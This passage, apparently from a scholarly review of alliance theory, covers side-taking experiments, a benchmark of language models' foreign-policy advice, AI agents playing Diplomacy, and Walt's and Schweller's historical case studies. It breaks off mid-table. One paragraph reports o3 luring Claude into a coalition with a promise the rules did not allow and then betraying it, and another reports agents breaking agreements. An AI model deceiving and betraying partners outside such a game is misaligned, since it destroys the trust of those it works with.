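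A larger group gives players more ways to align. In *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, eight people played for real money. When two of them came into conflict over a prize, each of the others supported whichever of the two they had ranked higher in their list of loyalties, and the player with more supporters won. Alliances formed quickly, and more of them formed when players could see one another's loyalties. Without communication, there was little sign that players simply backed the likely winner. When they could send public messages, some groups agreed to rotate their rankings to equalize earnings. Rotation is neither balancing nor bandwagoning, but anarchy makes such an agreement hard to enforce among states, and a state that was cheated could lose far more than the few dollars at stake for a player.

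Survey experiments come closer to the people who make foreign policy, but the better ones tend to test earlier steps, such as how people perceive threats, rather than which side they would join. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy ran experiments in the United States and China and found that feeling their own state is powerful makes people perceive greater threats, apparently because they rely more on gut feeling. A survey of Russian elites and a large body of text from American officials in the Cold War showed a similar pattern. If so, a leading power may exaggerate the threat from its challengers and could provoke the coalition it fears.

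### Language models as foreign-policy advisers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, wrote 100 scenarios about alliances and gave them to seven large language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. In each scenario, a model had to recommend either balancing or one alternative. The alternative was bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, power maximization (an aggressive bid for dominance) in 33, and buck-passing in 31. The researchers inserted different pairs of countries into each scenario, creating about 120 prompts per scenario on average, and weighted every scenario equally in the results.

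All seven models chose balancing more than 70% of the time. Mixtral 8x22B chose it most often and Gemini 1.5 Pro least often, with rates less than nine percentage points apart. Bandwagoning or buck-passing came second, depending on the model. Power maximization came last, and its highest rate was 6.67%, for Qwen2 72B.

The design inflates these differences, as Jensen and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model that answered at random would choose balancing 50% of the time, bandwagoning 18% and power maximization about 17%, because balancing was available in every scenario. The 70% balancing rate should therefore be compared with 50%. Power maximization was available in only a third of the scenarios, so Qwen's 6.67% means that it chose this aggressive option in about a fifth of the scenarios that offered it.

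The wording may also have affected the answers. In a sample scenario, a regional power is challenging a dominant one, and a neighbouring state can either "balance against the rise" of the challenger or "bandwagon" with it in hope of a more advantageous order. Language models are trained on many textbooks that treat balancing as the prudent policy, and a model could recognize the question from its vocabulary. The scenarios also did not systematically vary the strengths of the two sides, so they cannot show whether a model balances against power, against threat, or merely against whatever the question calls a rising state. All seven models date from 2024, and later systems may answer differently.

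The benchmark is still useful for finding biases in systems that governments might consult, which was its intended purpose. A ministry ought to know if its software recommends balancing whatever the circumstances. But the benchmark is close to worthless as evidence about governments themselves, because the models' answers derive from what people have written about states, including the theories being tested.

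### AI agents playing Diplomacy

AI systems playing the board game Diplomacy have something to win or lose. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so they can break any promise they have made.

Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, was the first AI agent to play the full game of Diplomacy at a high human level. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) examined about two dozen games between Cicero and people. It found that Cicero won mainly through better tactics and was less persuasive than human players, so a strong record in the game does not prove skill at building coalitions.

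Janos Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied broken promises more directly in 2022. Agents that could agree on joint moves beat agents that could not, but they were vulnerable to agents that made agreements and then broke them. When the honest agents retaliated against those that had cheated them, cheaters gained much less from breaking agreements. This supports the idea, absent from one-off models, that a leader that will need partners again has a reason to stop where it promised to, if those it cheats are still strong enough to punish it.

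General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every set 18 of them against one another. In one match he described, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to winning, but OpenAI's o3 organized a secret coalition to stop it. o3 recruited Gemini's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. Once the coalition had stopped Gemini, o3 betrayed Claude and won. The match followed the same sequence as the second war in the 4-3-2 illustration, but one match cannot show how often such coalitions form.

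In games like this, a researcher can replay the same position hundreds of times and change only the leader's size or its record of keeping promises, which is impossible with historical cases. But AI players have no voters, no real territory and nothing to lose after the game ends. The rules also encourage balancing, because a player who reaches 18 centres wins and everyone else loses. A leader therefore cannot offer its followers a secure second place, which is what makes bandwagoning attractive to real states. To test whether players balance only because of the rules, an experimenter would have to reward second place and see whether they still combine against the leader.

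## Case histories of threatened states: Walt's balance-of-threat theory

Stephen Walt used diplomatic history, rather than experiments, to test his claim that states ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. In the introduction to *The Origins of Alliances*, he complains that earlier writers offered many apt examples but rarely tested their general claims.

### Four sources of threat

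Walt names four things that make a state threatening. The first is aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, including its population, industry and armed forces. Waltz's theory relies on aggregate power alone. Walt keeps it as a factor because a state with more resources can do more harm if it chooses to.

Proximity matters because states can attack their neighbours more easily than they can attack distant countries. During the Second World War, when Soviet and British troops occupied Iran, the Shah told American officials that he especially valued the United States as an ally because it had "no contiguous frontiers and no selfish ends to serve in Iran" (quoted in Walt, *Testing theories of alliance formation*).

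Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's territory or independence without unacceptable losses. A rich state with a small army has little of it. Germany increased its offensive capability before 1914 by building a battle fleet, which its leaders expected to keep Britain out of a continental war. In February 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told his ambassador in London that Germany had not built the fleet in vain. But the fleet had helped to push Britain towards France and Russia, and Britain went to war with Germany six months later.

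Perceived intentions can turn others against even a weak state. Libya under Muammar Qaddafi had few resources, yet by the late 1980s the United States and France had used force against it and many other governments had imposed sanctions. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, later wrote that Britain did not object in theory to a strong group dominating Europe while that seemed to favour peace, and opposed such a group only when it became aggressive.

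Walt's four sources of threat can rank states differently, and he gives no formula for combining them. Suppose an analyst scores two states from 0 to 10 on power, proximity, offensive capability and hostile intent. A powerful but distant state scores 9, 2, 5 and 2, and a hostile neighbour scores 5, 8, 6 and 8. With equal weights, the neighbour is the greater threat by 27 to 18. If power counts four times as much as each other factor, the distant state is the greater threat by 45 to 42. An analyst who chooses the weights after seeing which alliance a state joined can therefore explain almost any choice.

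Walt concedes that the balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but replies that the balance of power is too. In *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), the alliance theorist Glenn Snyder raised a further problem. Walt wrote that threats are out of balance when one side is much more dangerous than the other, which implies that in a balance both sides are equally dangerous. Snyder thought it odd to call a defender dangerous, and he objected that "dangerous" does not distinguish what a state can do from what it is willing to do.

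### Coalitions larger than they needed to be

In both world wars, states kept joining a coalition after it was clearly the stronger one, which they should not have done if states balance against power alone. After Russia left the First World War and the United States entered it, the coalition against Germany and Austria-Hungary had 51.7% of the world's industrial production, more than twice its enemies' share. The coalition against Hitler had an even larger advantage in military spending.

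The political scientist William Riker argued that coalitions should be no larger than they need to be to win, because each extra member takes a share of the prize. Gamson's prediction that the two weaker players in a three-player game will combine rests on similar reasoning. Walt replies that states facing an especially dangerous enemy care more about defeating it than about dividing the gains, so they welcome more partners. He also thinks German and Japanese conduct helps explain why the Allies stayed together long after the outcome was clear, until both countries had surrendered unconditionally.

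The Second World War is weaker evidence for balance-of-threat theory than it looks. The two largest members of the Allied coalition, the Soviet Union and the United States, did not freely choose when to join the fighting, because Germany invaded the first and Japan attacked the second. Their entry shows that aggression creates enemies, but it reveals less about how states respond to a threatening power that has not attacked them.

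The Cold War is a better test because it lasted for decades and many governments did have a choice. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%. If the other industrial countries had simply balanced against the strongest state, they would have sided with Moscow, but most allied with Washington. By the late 1980s the American coalition had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet one and nearly twice the population, but about the same number of men under arms.

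Walt explains the imbalance by the other three sources of threat. The Soviet Union bordered or lay close to many of the countries it might attack. It planned to fight on the offensive, partly because it might have to fight on several fronts, and its official doctrine called for world revolution. Oceans separated the United States from most of its allies, and sea powers generally alarm other states less than land powers do. A defender of Waltz could answer that the Soviet army was the strongest force in Europe, so Western Europe was balancing against local power. China's conduct is harder to explain by ideology, since China was itself communist and moved towards the United States in the 1970s because it feared the Soviet Union.

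### The Middle East, 1955–79

Walt's main evidence comes from alliances in the Middle East, both among the region's states and between them and the superpowers. His history runs from the Baghdad Pact of 1955, which linked Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Pakistan and Britain, to the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. For each alignment, Walt asks which state posed the main threat and whether the new partner allied against that state or with it.

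According to a summary of *The Origins of Alliances* by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2001), Walt concludes that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances and that states balanced far more often than they bandwagoned. The superpowers chose partners to balance against each other. Middle Eastern states cared little about the global balance of power and mostly allied against their neighbours.

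Egypt's rise and isolation in the 1950s illustrate the method. Iraq tried to lead the region through the Baghdad Pact, which Syria and Saudi Arabia feared, so they allied with Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt. Jordan, which was vulnerable to Nasser's appeals to Arab nationalists, gave in to his pressure and accepted his leadership. Syria and Saudi Arabia were therefore balancing against Iraq, while Jordan was closer to bandwagoning with Egypt.

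Nasser's success then made him more threatening to his neighbours than Iraq was. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan broke with him and formed a counter-alliance with Iraq. When Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, Jordan and Iraq responded by forming their own union. By 1962, after Nasser had used propaganda to attack Syria, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, Egypt was isolated.

After its defeat by Israel in 1967, Egypt gradually gave up trying to dominate the Arab world, and Nasser's death in 1970 ended the attempt. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together, and Saudi Arabia hinted that it would use oil as a weapon to support them. Other Arab states could cooperate with Egypt more safely once it had stopped trying to rule them. But the 1967 defeat had also weakened Egypt, so it is unclear how much of this cooperation resulted from the change in its intentions.

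Walt's history also contains many failures to balance. Although the Arab states regarded Israel as a common enemy, they formed no effective alliance against it until 1973. During the War of Attrition of 1969–70, the other Arab states passed the buck to Egypt. A list of alliances covers only states that aligned, so it omits those that saw a threat and did nothing. Including them would lower the share that balanced. Schweller objects that Walt also leaves out unthreatened states that joined an aggressor for gain.

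The region was also unusually favourable to balancing. Two superpowers were competing to arm and protect its governments, so a threatened state could nearly always find a patron. Walt described the Middle East as a regional system inside a global one with two poles, and noted that its states preferred superpower support to help from each other. His finding therefore applies best to threatened states that can find a powerful ally.

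### Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan

In a second study, Walt followed the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan from the 1940s to the 1980s. He argues that each country allied against whichever state it found most threatening. Iran and Turkey feared the Soviet Union, Pakistan feared India, and India feared Pakistan and later China. A theory based on power alone would predict that all four leaned towards Moscow, because the United States was the strongest state throughout. If states bandwagon, Iran and Turkey should have been among the first to give in to the Soviet Union, because they bordered it. The evidence consists of four national histories, so it is better suited to showing why governments acted than to estimating how often states balance.

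Turkey clearly balanced against its powerful neighbour, the Soviet Union, by seeking to join NATO. In 1946 the Soviet Union had proposed that the two countries jointly control the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed Soviet bases there. The Turks told the Americans that they would resist by force, even alone. When they later applied to join NATO, Britain and France at first refused, arguing that Turkey was not European. Turkey overcame their resistance partly by sending troops to the Korean War.

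Iran also balanced in 1946 without a firm American promise. Even after the government had expelled its communist ministers, the American ambassador observed that Washington had mostly answered Iran's pleas for help by advising it to rely on the United Nations. In 1955 the Shah joined the Baghdad Pact against the wishes of the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He later refused a Soviet offer of aid and a 50-year non-aggression treaty in return for neutrality. Walt cites these decisions as evidence against the common belief in Washington that allies would defect at the first sign of American weakness.

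Pakistan allied with the United States in the 1950s mainly for help against India. General Mohammed Ayub Khan, who later became president, wrote that Indian hostility had forced Pakistan to look for allies. Pakistan also moved closer to China after China defeated India in a border war in 1962, and in 1964 it received a $64 million interest-free loan from Beijing. It was thus allied with the leading anti-communist power while befriending the largest communist country.

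India had not balanced against China before the war because its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, regarded China as a fellow victim of imperialism. During the fighting, India begged the United States to intervene. It then bought or received $92 million worth of arms from the United States by 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union by May 1964. In 1971, facing Pakistan and its Chinese and American friends, India signed a treaty with the Soviet Union. China had been large and close by throughout the 1950s, so India's behavior changed mainly because it saw China's intentions differently.

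Some of Walt's codings depend heavily on motive. Late in the Second World War, Turkey moved towards the Allies as Germany was losing, which looks like joining the winner. Walt calls it balancing because the Turks no longer feared Germany much and wanted British or American support against the Soviet Union. Turkey's conduct in the next few years fits that reading, but a researcher with only a list of who joined whom would have coded the decision as bandwagoning.

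Turkey and Iran improved their relations with Moscow in the 1960s and 1970s without leaving the Western camp. Walt treats this as consistent with his theory, because balancing "does not require unremitting hostility" to the threatening state. This is a sensible description of diplomacy, and it resembles what others call hedging. But it also means that friendly acts towards a threatening state don't count against balancing unless they become large concessions, and researchers may disagree about when a concession is large enough to count.

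### Ideology and foreign aid

Two governments with similar beliefs may ally because of those beliefs or because they share an enemy, so Walt tested ideology as a rival explanation to threat. He found a modest association between ideology and alliances in the Middle East. The Soviet Union consistently backed governments that called themselves progressive and opposed Western imperialism, while the United States supported monarchies and democracies. But in their relations with each other, Arab governments readily dropped ideological commitments when other interests were in danger.

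An ideology can also drive its followers apart. Pan-Arabism called for the Arabs to unite, but only one ruler could lead them, and the others stood to lose power. The union of Egypt and Syria lasted from 1958 until a coup in Damascus in 1961, and attempts to unite Egypt, Syria and Iraq in 1963 also collapsed. Monarchs cooperated more easily because monarchy does not require one king to obey another. Walt applied the same reasoning to international communism, whose claim to a single correct line helped turn the Soviet Union and China into enemies.

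Walt expects ideology to matter most when states are fairly secure, when it does not require them to give up sovereignty, and when a rival movement threatens their legitimacy. The last condition makes ideology hard to separate from threat as an explanation. When the Arab monarchies combined against Nasser's Egypt, they were defending their common form of government and also balancing against a state that was trying to overthrow it.

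Walt found little evidence that aid alone created allies by making recipients grateful or dependent. Donors mostly gave aid to governments that already shared an enemy with them, so aid and alignment went together without one causing the other. The Saudi and Jordanian break with Egypt in 1957 is a less clear case, because fear of Nasser and hope of American support both gave them reason to break. The United States had just offered the region's governments assistance under the Eisenhower Doctrine.

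Aid also gave donors less control than they expected. A recipient could turn to the other superpower, usually cared more about the issue in dispute, and grew less dependent as the aid made it stronger. Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, broke with Moscow despite extensive Soviet military help, restored relations in time for the 1973 war, and then gradually moved to the American side. India got 82% of its military imports from the Soviet Union in 1976–80 but kept rejecting Soviet proposals for a collective security system in Asia.

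Efforts to manipulate another country's domestic politics were even less effective, because they frightened the governments they were meant to win over. Walt's main exception is the influence of pro-Israeli groups on American policy. Their members belonged to a prosperous and well-organized community, other Americans accepted their lobbying as legitimate, and they pursued limited aims.

### When threatened states give in

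Walt expects a threatened state to bandwagon if it has no useful allies, or if it is too weak to add much to a coalition against the threat but close enough for the threatening state to punish it. He also expects bandwagoning when the outcome of a war looks settled, because resistance would then achieve nothing and joining the winner might secure better terms. States that bandwagon tend to hope that the threatening power will become less aggressive once they have given in.

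Finland after the Second World War met the first two conditions. It had lost a war to the Soviet Union, and in 1947 the Western powers accepted an armistice that had confirmed Soviet dominance in the area. Urho Kekkonen, who later became president, argued that if Finland allied with a great power, it would have to guard the Russian frontier, would be the first country an enemy overran, and would have little say over war and peace. Norway and Turkey also came under Soviet pressure, but they could get Western help and resisted.

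Whether allies are available depends partly on diplomacy. Walt suggests that Rome built a lasting empire in part because its enemies found it hard to coordinate. Once Renaissance states had developed a working system of diplomacy, dominating Europe became much harder. Fast-moving armies make allies less useful to small states, because help may arrive too late. Walt therefore expects that when attack is easy, great powers will balance more vigorously and weak states will bandwagon more often. His rule is consistent with Christensen and Snyder's account of the great powers before 1914 and adds a prediction about their smaller neighbours.

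The nearby threat in Central America was the United States. Cuba and Nicaragua balanced against it by aligning with each other and with the Soviet Union, and Walt calls them the obvious exceptions in the region. Guatemala's government under Jacobo Árbenz bought weapons from the Soviet bloc when the United States was trying to overthrow it, and fell in 1954. The Soviet Union was too far away to protect most governments in the region.

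Most states are weak, so these conditions could apply to a large share of them. Balancing may still have been the usual response in Walt's two regions because the Cold War gave weak states a choice of protectors. A study of weak states near a single dominant power would probably find more bandwagoning, as Walt's theory would predict.

### Reading intentions back from alliances

Perceived intentions help Walt explain cases that power cannot, but they are also the part of his theory that a researcher can most easily infer from the alliance itself. A blog post, *Literature Review* (2011), makes the related objection that it is unsurprising that states rarely ally with those who threaten them, because threats arise from disagreements over policy and allies need to agree about policy.

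The blog's point is fair for voluntary alliances, but weaker states can be forced to accept an ally they dislike. Kekkonen disagreed with the Soviet Union on many issues and still chose accommodation. Some of Walt's evidence avoids the circularity problem. Moscow made its demands on Turkey several years before Turkey joined NATO, and Nehru's friendly statements about China match India's failure to balance in the 1950s. The evidence about Turkey's earlier move towards the Allies is weaker, because Turkey's later fear of Moscow could influence how historians interpret its motives in 1945.

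### The democracies and Hitler

Robert Kaufman objects that the democracies were slow to balance against Hitler. The objection is serious because Germany should have been an easy case for Walt's theory. It was populous and industrial, bordered France, and was rearming quickly. Walt answers that Hitler's aims remained ambiguous until after Munich, which makes the timing of balancing depend almost entirely on intentions. If that is right, an aggressive state can delay resistance for years by keeping its aims unclear, even while its power and offensive capability grow openly.

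Glenn Snyder agreed with Kaufman that the diplomacy of the 1930s did not support the claim that balancing predominates, though he allowed that the decade was hardly typical. Walt himself listed the Nazi–Soviet pact and several East European alignments with Germany as bandwagoning. The East European states fit his conditions for bandwagoning, since they were weak and had little reason to trust French or British help. The Soviet Union fits them badly, since it was a great power and the western democracies were at least possible allies.

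British politics raises another difficulty. Kevin Narizny, in *The Political Economy of Alignment*, traced Britain's decisions about European alignments from 1905 to 1939 and found that its political parties consistently took opposing positions. He attributes this to the economic interests of each party's supporters. Yet all the parties faced the same Germany, with an army of the same strength and at the same distance. Walt could say that they perceived Germany's intentions differently, but then a forecaster would need to know which party would be in office and why it saw the danger as it did.

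### Rulers with enemies at home

Deborah Larson, Steven David, and Michael Barnett and Jack Levy argue that Walt paid too little attention to domestic threats, and that weak governments often choose allies to help them survive at home. David calls this omnibalancing, meaning that rulers balance against internal as well as external threats. A ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion may even come to terms with a hostile foreign power to deal with the plotters. By Walt's definition the state has bandwagoned, although the ruler was balancing against the greatest personal danger.

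Barnett and Levy (1991), in *Domestic sources of alliances and alignments*, write that such rulers can respond to a threat by raising more taxes and soldiers from their own people or by getting money and weapons from an ally. Raising taxes and soldiers at home keeps foreign policy independent but may provoke unrest, while relying on an ally gives up some independence but spares the government's supporters the extra burden. Two governments facing the same foreign enemy may therefore act differently if one is less secure at home.

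Barnett and Levy study Egypt from 1962 to 1973, a case that overlaps with Walt's. Nasser had nationalized much of Egyptian industry in 1961, partly to protect his government from potential enemies after the break with Syria. He then sent troops into Yemen's civil war while Egypt's net foreign borrowing fell from 83 million Egyptian pounds in 1963–64 to 57 million in 1966–67. Barnett and Levy conclude that domestic political and economic constraints shaped Egypt's choice between mobilizing its own resources and relying on allies, and that alliances helped Egypt against domestic as well as foreign threats. Their account is compatible with Walt's explanation of whom Egypt allied against, and it adds an explanation of why Egypt wanted allies instead of more arms of its own.

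Later work on the same region supports the critics' view of how small states rank dangers. *Security Exchange Theory* (Chamberlain 2014) studied great-power military support to Middle Eastern states, using case histories for 1952–61 and statistics for 1952–79. Chamberlain argues that small states arrange their forces against the greatest threat to the regime, which may not be the threat that worries their patron. Support was larger when patron and small state agreed about the danger and when the patron valued the small state's contribution to its plans. Chamberlain measured transfers of security goods rather than just which side each state took, so his results do not directly overturn Walt's count of alliances.

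Walt conceded part of this argument in 1988. He noted that American aid had helped Pakistan's ruling elite maintain its dominance over rival ethnic groups, so the alliance served against both internal and external threats. He also attributed Iran's break with the United States after the 1979 revolution mainly to domestic politics and ideology. But Dulles had opposed Iran's entry into the Baghdad Pact because he feared it would endanger the Shah's position at home, and the Shah joined anyway, in this case putting the foreign threat ahead of his domestic enemies.

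Walt did not think revolutionary Iran refuted his theory. He wrote that as the revolution's fervour faded, the nearness of the Soviet Union should encourage Iran to restore at least amicable relations with Washington. Iran had not done so by the time the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

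## Case histories of ambitious states: Schweller's bandwagoning for profit

Walt studied regions in which every government had a foreign enemy to fear, while Schweller looked at governments that wanted more than they had. He found that many of them joined the stronger side even though nobody was threatening them. He also argued that balancing to keep what one has is a heavier burden than bandwagoning for gain, because a balancer has to pay for arms and may have to fight a strong enemy. Most states therefore avoid balancing when they can. A state that joins the likely winner expects to give up little, though Italy lost a great deal after doing so in 1940.

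Schweller therefore considers it misleading to ask whether balancing or bandwagoning is more common, because states balance and bandwagon for different purposes. He regards aggression as the true opposite of balancing, since aggressors apply the pressure that balancers resist. Yet some governments do face a direct choice between balancing and bandwagoning, as Stalin did in 1940 when the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged him to help restore the European balance of power against Germany. Stalin refused, saying that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany and that he would work to prevent its return.

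### Which states to study

Schweller also objects that Walt's cases involve governments in obvious danger. Such governments have few options, so their resistance is weak evidence of what states generally prefer. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers compared them to people in a burning house, nearly all of whom will run for the exits. A harder test of the claim that states balance would be an unthreatened state that opposes a predator anyway to protect its long-term security, but Walt's two regions don't provide one.

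Other writers then applied Walt's finding more widely than his cases justified. Eric Labs ranked bandwagoning last among the choices of small states, but he left out small states that joined an aggressor for spoils. Van Evera called bandwagoning rare in history. Yet he defended the American deployment against Iraq in 1990–91 partly by arguing that Syria, Jordan, Yemen and Lebanon might succumb to Iraq if it went on from Kuwait to take the other Gulf states.

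States can also join the stronger side for safety when neither side threatens them more than the other. Early in the War of the Spanish Succession, the Italians had no strong attachment to either the Bourbons or the Habsburgs. They went over to Austria after its army beat the French at Chiari because they feared being on the losing side. Walt's definition of bandwagoning does not cover them, because Austria was not the main source of danger. Schweller's emphasis on gain does not fit them well either. Waltz's simpler definition, joining the stronger side, describes them best.

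### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller's alternative, the balance of interests, compares how much a state would sacrifice to extend what it values with how much it would sacrifice to defend what it already has. The state's interest is the first amount minus the second, which is positive for a revisionist state and negative for a status-quo state. Waltz in effect assumes that it is negative for every state. Schweller lets it vary and names four types of state.

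| Type | What it will pay for | How it tends to behave | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Much to defend, little to extend | Balances or passes the buck | Satisfied great powers |
| Lamb | Little for either | Gives in, follows the trend or keeps its distance | Czechoslovakia, Romania and France in the 1930s |
| Jackal | Much to defend, more to extend | Follows a stronger state for a share of the spoils | Italy and Hungary in the 1930s |
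| Wolf | Far more to extend than to defend | Attacks and accepts great risks | Louis XIV, Napoleon, Hitler |

Lions have the best reason to defend the existing order because they usually built it and benefit most from it. Lambs are weak, or too divided at home to act. Some keep their distance from states in more immediate danger, hoping the aggressor will attack them last. That can be sensible, because the aggressor may first exhaust itself, fall out with its partners, lose support at home or frighten stronger states into resisting. Wolves do not bandwagon, because they lead the bandwagon others join. Hitler, who led one such state, told his commanders in August 1939, "We have nothing to lose; we have everything to gain."

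An analyst cannot separate these types on a single scale. Suppose the analyst scores, from 0 to 10, how much a state would sacrifice to extend what it has and how much it would sacrifice to defend it. A lamb that scores 1 and 2 has an interest of −1, the first score minus the second. A state that scores 8 and 9 has the same interest, although it would fight hard for either purpose. Schweller offers no procedure for measuring the two scores.

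Without earlier evidence of a state's aims, it is easy to infer its type from what it did. Schweller lists France in the 1930s as a lamb that bandwagoned with Hitler, but France declared war on Germany in 1939. Hungary is a more convincing example of an ambitious state, because it had lost most of its territory after the First World War and had demanded land back long before Hitler had any to offer.

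Schweller also applies the idea to whole systems, which he expects to be stable when status-quo states are much stronger than revisionist ones. After 1815, all the war-weary great powers accepted the peace settlement and managed Europe together through the Concert of Europe. Balancing returned with the Crimean War, when a revived France no longer accepted the settlement. In 1994, Schweller thought a new concert was likely because the major powers were coming to agree on an acceptable order. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against that forecast. A defender could reply that Russia had become revisionist since 1994, but would have to show that the change was visible before the invasion.

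### Ways of joining the stronger side

Jackals are states that follow a predator for a share of what it takes. After the Munich agreement of September 1938, German and Italian arbitrators pressed Czechoslovakia to give Hungary a broad strip of land. Hungary joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact the following February. In March, when Germany broke up the rest of Czechoslovakia, Hitler gave Hungary more territory, and in April Hungary left the League of Nations. A strong predator may not need a jackal's army, and rewards the jackal mainly to keep it out of an opposing coalition. Schweller calls the jackal's strategy predatory buck-passing, because the jackal leaves the hardest part of the conquest to someone else.

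Piling on means joining the winner when a war is already decided. Schweller finds it at the end of most major wars, and his examples include Italy's entry into the First World War in May 1915 and Romania's in 1916. Those two fit poorly, because the war lasted until November 1918 and neither government could have known who would win. Turkey is a better example, because it declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945, a week before the deadline to qualify for the founding conference of the United Nations.

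States may also join a side because it looks like the wave of the future. During the Cold War, many poorer countries thought communism had benefited the Soviets and Chinese and expected it to benefit them too. Schweller judged that the success of the Sputnik satellite won over more of these countries than Soviet military pressure ever could. Japan had moved away from Germany after the Nazi–Soviet pact, but the German victories of May 1940 revived Japanese enthusiasm for the Axis and left the French and Dutch colonies in Asia exposed. "Don't miss the bus" became the catchphrase in Japan. A related form of bandwagoning is the domino effect, in which one event sets off a chain of others among closely linked neighbours. American presidents feared that communism would spread this way, but Schweller thought the 1993 agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization might spread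 peace in a similar way.

Schweller writes that the prospect of gain is common to all these forms of bandwagoning, but some of his own examples do not fit. Turkey wanted to stay neutral and gave way to Allied pressure, and China joined the First World War for protection from Japan and Russia. He also counts the 1991 coalition against Iraq as piling on, because it was overwhelmingly stronger than its enemy. Under Walt's definition the coalition was balancing, since Iraq had just conquered one neighbour and might have attacked others. Counting such cases as bandwagoning makes it look common, and Walt's restriction to threatened states does the same for balancing.

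### Louis XIV before the Dutch War

Louis XIV's preparations for war against the Dutch are among Schweller's clearest examples of a leader buying partners. In 1668, Louis had already secretly agreed with one natural opponent, the Habsburg emperor Leopold I, on how to divide the Spanish empire in the future. France was to inherit the Southern Netherlands, Franche-Comté, Naples, Sicily, Spanish Navarre and the Philippines, and Louis gave up his claim to the Spanish crown in return.

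England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic had formed the Triple Alliance in the same year to restrain Louis, but he broke it up. In the Treaty of Dover of June 1670, he promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary for joining an attack on the Dutch in 1672. Sweden changed sides in April 1672. Between 1670 and 1672 Louis also offered subsidies to several German princes, including the rulers of Saxony, Bavaria, Cologne and Münster. Leopold did not become an ally, but he signed a neutrality agreement in November 1671. When the war began, the Dutch had almost no allies against France.

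Louis's deals did not last. Leopold joined the Dutch in 1673, and England made peace with the Dutch the next year. Louis still won the war, but his rewards had only delayed a coalition and weakened it at the start, when surprise and numbers mattered most.

The prospect of profit that drew followers to Louis XIV could also lead them to leave, and his partners deserted him more quickly when he seemed likely to lose. During the War of the Spanish Succession, Portugal and the Duke of Savoy went over to his enemies, hoping to gain at Spain's expense. By October 1703 his only remaining allies were Spain, Cologne and Bavaria.

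### Napoleon's partners, 1805–13

In August 1805 Napoleon promised to take every opportunity to increase the power and splendour of Bavaria's ruling house, and Bavaria promised him 20,000 troops. The ruler of Baden, who had gained a good deal of land with French support in 1802–03, also signed a treaty. In the preamble he explained that renewed war threatened the independence of the German Empire's states, although he was joining that empire's enemy. In 1806 Napoleon brought Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt into his Confederation of the Rhine and enlarged them with land taken from their tiny neighbours.

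He treated the great powers less consistently.

| State | What France offered or took | Had France just defeated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria, 1805 | Offered to enlarge its power in return for troops | No |
| Russia, 1807 | Offered Finland and control over European Turkey | Yes, at Friedland |
| Prussia, 1807 | Took a third of its territory and left garrisons there | Yes, at Jena |
| Austria, 1809 | Took most of its possessions in Italy, Illyria and Germany | Yes, at Wagram |

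Tsar Alexander I accepted the offer at Tilsit and told Napoleon he would be his second against England. He was to close Russia to British trade, press Denmark and Sweden to do the same, and send ships to help take Gibraltar. When Austria fought France again in 1809, Alexander could have used the war to restrain Napoleon, but he let Austria lose.

Prussia would have accepted a similar arrangement. Its foreign minister, Karl von Hardenberg, had advised Alexander to propose an alliance of all three powers that would fight England and redraw the map of Europe. Napoleon refused to admit Prussia as a partner. He demanded an indemnity of no fixed amount and kept his troops in Prussia until it paid, so he could prolong the occupation by asking for more.

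Napoleon then turned on his partners. In 1808 he put his brother on the throne of Spain, which had been his ally, and in 1812 he invaded Russia. In Schweller's account, these attacks created the coalition that British diplomacy had failed to build.

The timing allows another explanation. Napoleon's invasion turned Russia from a partner into an enemy, but it also destroyed much of his army, so other states may have joined the war against him because he could at last be beaten. Schweller's account of Austria fits both explanations. He describes Austria as taking revenge in 1813, but elsewhere lists it among the states that piled on when Napoleon's defeat looked certain.

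### Reward or defeat?

Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, rejects the view that the powers joined Napoleon for gain. He examines why five countries left the British-led coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815. Of the ten departures he lists, eight followed a defeat, an invasion, an occupation or the threat of one. One of the other two resulted from a quarrel over Poland, and the other from Tsar Paul's hostility to Britain. In Whiteneck's view, a state that signs a treaty after its army is destroyed has submitted, and its later conduct shows what it really wanted. Britain was at war with France for 22 years of the period, Russia for 13½, Austria for 13, Spain and Portugal for 10 each, and Prussia for 8.

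Whiteneck allows that a state which joined France before any threat or battle would be good evidence for bandwagoning. Bavaria seems to meet that standard, since it signed its treaty about two months before the French victory at Ulm and more than three months before Austerlitz. Yet Whiteneck writes that France gained Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg through Austria's defeat, and his list of departures omits the middle-sized German states, which are Schweller's best cases. He is more convincing on Prussia and Austria. Russia is a mixed case, because Alexander came to terms only after a crushing defeat but then received an offer that would have left him with more territory than before.

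Whiteneck also discusses Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, who attributed weak balancing to a repeated game in which Napoleon combined rewards with threats that his victories made believable. Whiteneck's own version has two small games, one with active British leadership and one without. France either offers a reward or threatens punishment, and a continental state either joins the coalition against France or stays out. The table below lists the continental state's ranking of each outcome first and France's second, with 4 as the best.

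| | France offers a reward | France threatens punishment |
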